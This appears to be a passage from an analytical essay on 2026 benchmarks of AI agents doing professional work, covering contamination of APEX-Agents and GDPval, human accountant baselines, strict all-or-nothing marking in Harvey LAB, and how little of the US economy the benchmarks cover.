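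The lower scores on GDPval Extended are weak evidence of contamination. Models would be expected to score lower on new tasks if they had learned the public ones during training, but the new tasks may also be harder. Mercor's new questions for Humanity's Last Exam clearly don't match the originals in difficulty. The four models with both scores did 7 to 26 points better on the new questions, although the originals had been public since early 2025.

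On Mercor's leaderboard from early September, the top five models averaged 84.0% on the original GDPval tasks and 61.3% on the new ones. In November, the top five averaged 86.9% and 72.4%, a gain of only 3 points on the original tasks but 11 on the new ones. If models had mainly been memorising public answers, scores on the original tasks should have risen at least as much. More likely, newer models are better at this kind of work, and the original scores had little room left to rise.

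Training on the tasks that Mercor sells could also have produced this pattern, because a model might learn the style of the new GDPval tasks from Mercor's tasks without seeing the new ones.

The new tasks separate the models better than the originals do. In September, Claude Fable 5 had by far the lowest score of the five models on the original tasks, 78.6%, but the highest on the new ones, 65.3%. A difference of one or two points on the original tasks is now weak evidence of which model would do better on unfamiliar work.

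### Could models have learned the APEX-Agents answers?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks whose solutions are public. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reported that every model it checked had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. Models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, particularly when the description left out details that the tests required, because they already knew those details.

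APEX-Agents 1.0 was open to the same problem. Its tasks and answer keys had been public since January, and many requests needed clearer specifications. A model that had memorised an answer could correctly choose between the mean and the median even if no file specified which to use. Version 1.1 reduces this advantage because an agent can now find those details in the files, but version 1.1's answers are public too. The FAQ on Mercor's leaderboard page describes the full set as private, yet the dataset Mercor released in September contains all 240 tasks with an expert answer for each. The licence forbids training on them, which should discourage deliberate use but can't prevent copies from entering a developer's training data by accident.

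Having seen the new answers probably did little to raise models' scores in October and November, since Mercor had published those answers only about a month before Gemini 4 Argon reached 82.4%. But the model had much longer to learn the original tasks, from which Mercor chose the 240. Where Mercor's changes to the files changed the answer, a model that repeated the old answer would fail.

Argon's results on other tests also suggest that it probably didn't get most of its APEX-Agents score from memorised answers. It leads APEX-1, whose 400 tasks are secret, and it leads the new tasks in GDPval Extended. A model that was weak at professional work and had only memorised the APEX-Agents answers wouldn't lead those tests. Some of Argon's 82.4% could still come from answers it had seen.

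Training on similar tasks is probably a larger influence. Mercor nearly doubled some open models' scores without training them on any of the benchmark's tasks, and its customers include the developers of most of the leading models. These developers don't disclose how much such data they use, so its effect is hard to measure. Unlike memorised answers, habits learned this way, such as checking the mail or running code, can help with a real client's files, though perhaps less than the benchmark score suggests.

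### The same models on all three tests

By late 2026, the leading models no longer scored lowest on the test where they had to find their own material. The table shows the models with scores on APEX-Agents 1.1 and at least one of the other tests. The APEX-Agents scores are Pass@1 and the rest are mean scores. A dash means Mercor didn't list the model among the leaders for that test.

| Model | APEX-1 | GDPval, run by Mercor | GDPval Extended | APEX-Agents 1.1 |
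|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.0% | – | – | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81.1% | 85.9% | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 76.9% | – | – | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 86.5% | 70.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 88.3% | 75.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 86.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The three Gemini models with scores on both benchmarks averaged 2.2 points higher on APEX-Agents than on APEX-1. A year earlier, the four models tested on both had averaged 46.9 points lower on APEX-Agents. The reversal is larger than it looks because APEX-Agents gives no partial credit.

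The three Claude models scored 11 to 18 points lower on APEX-Agents than on the original GDPval tasks. Their scores on the new GDPval tasks were about the same as on APEX-Agents.

This doesn't show that finding the material has become easy, or that supplying it no longer helps, because the benchmarks differ in other ways that could each change scores by more than two points. Models can't run code on APEX-1, and its much longer rubrics may include wrong or optional criteria that keep even excellent answers below 100%. Mercor has also audited the APEX-Agents tasks three times for clarity, while the APEX-1 tasks have stayed the same.

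The reversal shows that AI agents can get better at searching through a project's files. The Gemini 4 models now search and reason well enough to pass about four in five of Mercor's revised tasks. In January, a reader could reasonably have thought that models were good at professional reasoning but would remain poor at finding the information they needed.

Scores on APEX-1 have also risen more steadily than those on APEX-Agents. The best score on the same 400 secret tasks rose from 67% in December 2025 (Mercor, 2025) to 81.1% in late November 2026, so the share of criteria that the leading model missed fell by about 43% in a year. On APEX-Agents 1.1, the leading model's failure rate halved in under three months, from 31.4% to 15.8%. This faster improvement may be partly because there is more to gain from training an agent to search and use tools.

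Progress has been uneven across the three jobs. Consulting was the hardest job for the launch models on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, scored 22.7% on it. Gemini 4 Neon now scores 95.3%, so it fails fewer than four of the 80 consulting tasks on an average run. Clearer tasks may have helped most in consulting, where the right ranking of markets or employees can depend on a method that the original files didn't specify. In law, the best score rose only from 73.4% in September to 76.7% in November, so most of the leading models' failures are now on legal tasks.

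## Human baselines and fuller tests of professional work

Gemini 4 Carbon passes 84.2% of the APEX-Agents tasks, but Mercor hasn't published a pass rate for human professionals, so the score doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than experienced bankers, consultants and lawyers. Experts redid 96 of the original tasks, but Mercor didn't report their pass rate. In the closest comparison, Mercor gave 12 accountants simplified versions of accounting tasks from another of its benchmarks.

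### The accounting benchmark

That benchmark is APEX-Accounting, which Mercor released in July 2026 with the company Ramp. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that it builds on tests Ramp developed for Stack, its AI platform for accountants. Ramp therefore has a commercial interest in the subject too.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, each at month-end, when accountants close the books. The agent gets a short request that usually names no files and doesn't explain methods a competent accountant would know. It has to find and read an average of 7.5 files, and it answers with a message. Rubrics average 13.7 criteria, and the main measure is the mean score.

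In a published example, the agent checks how a law firm has recorded costs it pays on behalf of clients. The firm has booked $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as its own expense, when it should have recorded them as money advanced to a client. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found the bills but never opened the document that determined how to record them. It took a zero balance in the client advances account as a sign that nothing was wrong, and met 11 of the 24 criteria.

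Claude Fable 5 had the highest mean score in the first results, 56.4%, but its Pass@1 was only 9.5%. No model passed more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, and every model failed every attempt on the same 93 of the 160 tasks.

These scores understate how well models do ordinary bookkeeping. Mercor's experts wrote 599 candidate tasks, and the leading models scored so well on them that Mercor kept only the ten hardest companies, with 16 tasks each. It also removed 24 tasks in which the agent was supposed to ask for clarification or decline. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that real accountants constantly have to decide when to ask a question.

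Finding the material no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the best models. A judge model sorted 74 low-scoring runs by the three leading models into types of failure. Reasoning errors accounted for 72%, and incomplete searches and missed instructions together accounted for about a quarter. In one case, Claude Fable 5 found a programme director's report, treated it as a donor's written permission, and released $15,000 that the charity wasn't yet allowed to spend. The sample is small, and a run can fail for more than one reason. In its mistake at the law firm, for example, Muse Spark 1.1 left a file unopened and then made a bad inference.

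By late November, Gemini 4 Argon had the top mean score, at 71.5%. The benchmark had shrunk to 100 tasks by then, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports on 12 accountants Mercor hired to do simplified versions of these tasks. Barton calls them junior, but all were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years of experience. Each of the four tasks was set at a month-end close and required the accountants to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and submit a table of results.

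| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Range of scores | 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement. Among older models, OpenAI's o3 surpassed the average accountant in spring 2025, and GPT-5 scored about 69%.

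No accountant seems to have got a whole task right, so their Pass@1 would have been zero. Qualified people can therefore also score very low under all-or-nothing grading, so the human pass rate on APEX-Agents may not be close to 100%.

The study is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 beats these accountants on these four tasks, but not of much more. A model with a true success rate of 86% would still succeed on all twenty attempts about 5% of the time. The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation, because repeating the same four tells us little about other accounting work.

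The simplification also matters. Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score on the simplified tasks but isn't among the top five on the full APEX-Accounting benchmark, where fifth place is 67.1%. If Mercor has run it on the full benchmark, it scored 67.1% or less. The accountants would probably have scored lower on the full tasks too, so their 37% can't serve as a human baseline for that benchmark, let alone for APEX-Agents.

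Even the simplified tasks were unusual. The originals were meant to defeat AI models, and their hidden requirements build on each other, so one overlooked number can ruin most of an answer. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never seen the company's books before. One task writer said "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

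Another group of experts did far better on 20 tasks from the full benchmark. Benchek and colleagues had them redo the tasks from scratch, with only the request and the files, to check the answer key. Their answers differed from the key on 3 of 276 criteria, all in the same task. Taken at face value, that is a 95% pass rate on the tasks they tried, compared with the best model's 9.5% on the whole benchmark.

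That is hard to reconcile with an average of 37% on easier versions. The experts who checked the key may have been more senior or had more time. Mercor may also have counted a disagreement only when the key was in doubt, not when the expert had made a mistake. I would treat the 37% as what accountants score in an hour or two with unfamiliar files. They could score much higher with more time and help.

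The cost comparison also values the accountants' time at the median US wage for the job and leaves out the time someone would spend checking the model's work. Harder tasks can cost much more. When Benchek and colleagues allowed up to $50 per task on the full benchmark, Claude Fable 5 spent $32.36 per run, or roughly $4.30 for each criterion it met. Muse Spark 1.1 scored almost as well for $5.25 per run, or about $0.74 per criterion. Both models are still cheaper than the accountants in the study, but the gap is far smaller than the 49-fold difference Barton reports.

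Mercor's customers make the models that won, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Barton acknowledges the main limits, including that the tasks left out client communication and tested the skills models are best at, such as searching files and following detailed instructions.

### Isolated tasks and whole jobs

Even a reliable human baseline would cover only the tasks in the test. Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all leave out much of what surrounds a task at work. The AI gets one fixed request, works alone and hands in its output. In an office, people find out what a client wants over several exchanges and revise the work after feedback. They must also consider their firm's policies and strategy, which rarely affect a benchmark task.

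In all three tests, a person has already decided what needs doing and described it clearly, so a high score shows that AI can carry out a defined assignment. Brand and Burnham expect very high scores to change professions in the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. They don't think such scores would mean that AI could do a whole job from start to finish.

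The results since then mostly fit this argument. Scores on APEX-Agents have risen sharply, but agents still can't ask questions during the test. The Remote Labor Index has moved a little closer to real work, because its July setup included a second agent that acted as a client and sent work back. Barton also notes that AI has added little, if anything, to US productivity growth, despite rapidly rising benchmark scores. This could be because the tests leave out important parts of jobs, but it could also be because companies are slow to adopt AI.

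The argument is about whether AI can replace a whole job, but a profession could shrink even if AI can't do that. By GDPval's time estimates, a professional who only had to check a perfect model's work would be about 3.6 times as fast as one working without AI. A firm with a fixed amount of work might then need fewer people, even if each still had a full job of delegating and checking.

Several benchmarks from 2026 use assignments that are closer to complete pieces of professional work. Checking whether models that do well on APEX-Agents also do well on these benchmarks is a better test of Brand and Burnham's argument.

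### Finished documents and strict marking

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) requires the finished document a junior lawyer would hand to a partner. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain that each task consists of an instruction averaging 50 words and the files from one client's case or deal.

One task concerns the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. A partner wants a memo for the deal team and the board on every contract clause that a change of ownership would trigger. The files include eight important contracts and other documents that may not matter. The agent has to find the clauses, rate the risk from each and recommend what to do.

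The rubric for this memo has 57 criteria covering nine legal problems planted in the files. Some criteria are simple, such as noticing that an exclusive licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others require the agent to add up the financial exposure or reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently. The memo passes only if it meets all 57. Grupen and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a report that identifies eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, since a missed risk could change the price or come to light after the deal closes.

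According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, the benchmark now has 1,749 tasks and more than 100,000 criteria, an average of at least 57 per task. In Mercor's November run, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest Pass@1 score, 27.4%. Its Pass@1 score on APEX-Agents was 82.4%.

The strict marking could explain most of that difference. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives both kinds of score for a separate set of 120 private LAB tasks. Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but passed only 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 of the 28 models passed none. Suppose a model had a 93.6% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others:

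- On a task with four criteria, about the average for APEX-Agents, it would pass 77% of the time (0.936⁴).
- On a task with 57 criteria, it would pass about 2% of the time (0.936⁵⁷).

Real errors cluster in some tasks, which is why Claude Fable 5 passed more than 2%. But the same accuracy on each point can produce a high score on APEX-Agents and a very low one on LAB.

A low LAB score therefore means that most of the drafts contain at least one mistake or omission that a partner would have to catch, though they may still be useful. Drafts by human associates often contain such errors too, which is one reason partners review them. Grupen and colleagues don't report how often an associate would pass. The results fit Brand and Burnham's picture of delegation and checking quite well. A draft that is right on more than 90% of points could save a lawyer a lot of time, but only if the lawyer can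 find the remaining errors without redoing the work.

Long rubrics can also miss invented claims. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* explains that a later version of the organisation's LAB test gives a document no credit if it contains a material claim that the source files don't support, even if it meets every criterion. Scores from different organisations' runs of LAB therefore don't belong in one ranking. Vals AI, which runs the benchmark on Harvey's held-out tasks, also warns against comparing its results with those from Artificial Analysis.

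### Scattered files and problems nobody mentioned

AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis released in June 2026, resembles the clutter of a real company more closely than APEX-Agents does. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes 91 tasks in four projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, and the exported messages include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. Agents must produce deliverables such as financial models and board presentations.

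At launch, Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria, so strict marking doesn't fully explain the low score.

Artificial Analysis also counted the files an agent must read to meet each criterion. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the request, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. This is some of the most direct evidence of how much scattered information lowers scores, because both figures come from one benchmark. The 15-point drop may overstate the effect of searching, since a criterion that draws on five files probably also takes more reasoning. The models also failed about 45% of the criteria that required no search, so they would still have done badly if given every relevant file.

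Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the current AA-Briefcase leaderboard in early December with a rating of 1811. The leaderboard only ranks models against each other, so it can't show how much the share of fully correct tasks has risen since June.

Professionals sometimes need to notice what a client didn't ask about, and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this in tax. Surge AI, which like Mercor sells training data, built 50 assignments with 1,789 files in total. In one, Anna asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would let her keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, which requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. But she moved out in August 2024, so she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra never mentioned this deadline in five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it every time.

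Another client assumes its business operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' jobs shows work in five states, so it may owe taxes in all five. APEX-Agents tasks can also depend on a detail buried in the files, but in those tasks the agent can't answer the question without it. Anna's question can be answered correctly without mentioning the deadline, so an agent has to look further without being prompted.

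An attempt on DAYJOB: Tax passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in October with 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at every assignment, as in Anna's case, they passed 27, 24 and 23 of 250 attempts, and these differences are too small to rank them reliably. Claude Sonnet 5.5 does much better on APEX-Agents, where it passes 75.5% of the tasks.

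*Agents' Last Exam* covers the widest range of industries of these tests. In the benchmark's paper, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that high benchmark scores haven't led to much economic use in many professions because the benchmarks don't measure sustained work on real projects. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund *Agents' Last Exam*, says that every task is a project an expert had already completed and that code grades the results without human judges. According to the company, the current version has 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best agent's pass rate is 26%. On the hardest group of tasks, agents averaged 2.6%.

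Grading by code makes results easy to reproduce and rules out bias from a judge model. It also limits the benchmark to work whose outcome a program can check, which would exclude much of the advice that DAYJOB: Tax covers.

### What makes these tests harder

| Test | Tasks | What the agent hands in | What counts as a pass | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 240 | Usually a message | All criteria, about 4 per task | 84.2% (November) |
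| Harvey LAB, run by Mercor | 1,749 | Legal documents | All criteria, about 57 per task | 27.4% (November) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 122 | Project files | Checks run by code | 26% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 | Tax returns, workpapers and advice | 95% of criteria | 10.8% (October) |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | Spreadsheets, presentations and memos | All criteria | 3% (June) |

The low scores have different causes. On LAB, they come mostly from how the work is marked, since the best models meet over 90% of the criteria. On AA-Briefcase, the best models also miss many of the individual criteria, so the work itself is harder for them. APEX-Accounting lies in between. Its best Pass@1 in July was 47 points below the same model's mean score, which was itself only 56.4%.

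Having to produce a finished document probably makes a task harder, because an agent can lose marks for a poor chart or a missing section as well as for a wrong conclusion. It is unclear how much harder. Three of the launch models scored only 5 to 7 points lower on APEX-Agents tasks that required a file, though the rubrics were short. On AA-Briefcase, the two models with the best presentation scores looked at images of their work 21 and 12 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. Some poor presentation may therefore come from a habit of not checking the output, as with GPT-5's formatting on GDPval.

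These tests only partly close the gap that Brand and Burnham described. Agents in AA-Briefcase do each task in a separate run and don't carry over what they produced in earlier weeks, so a bad decision in week one doesn't affect their later tasks. LAB gives the agent a single instruction and a closed set of files. Passing every task on both would show that a model can do demanding assignments from start to finish, but not that it can find out what a client wants or handle a disagreement with a colleague.

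### How much of the economy the tests cover

Even a benchmark that tests banking analysts, consultants and corporate lawyers well covers only a tiny part of the workforce. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, the government database that OpenAI also used for GDPval. O*NET divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

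By this measure, the benchmarks cover at least one task in 208 of the 923 occupations (23%) and 924 of the 18,797 tasks overall (5%). The covered occupations average only four or five covered tasks each, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks. The tasks listed for lawyers, for instance, include presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants as well as drafting documents.

Mercor estimates that Americans spend about 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. The estimate is rough because it combines the model's matching with another set of model-generated estimates of how long people spend on each task. Mercor's selection of benchmarks also affects the estimate, making coverage look lower, because the company left out tests that the best models have nearly mastered and limited the number for each type of job.

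Even so, a longer list of benchmarks would probably show similarly uneven coverage. Mercor's map covers 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of the 62 in education. Some of the missing work is physical or takes place face to face, which no agent in a file system could do. But office work also has large gaps. The benchmarks cover lawyers heavily and barely cover legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three occupations to a similar degree.
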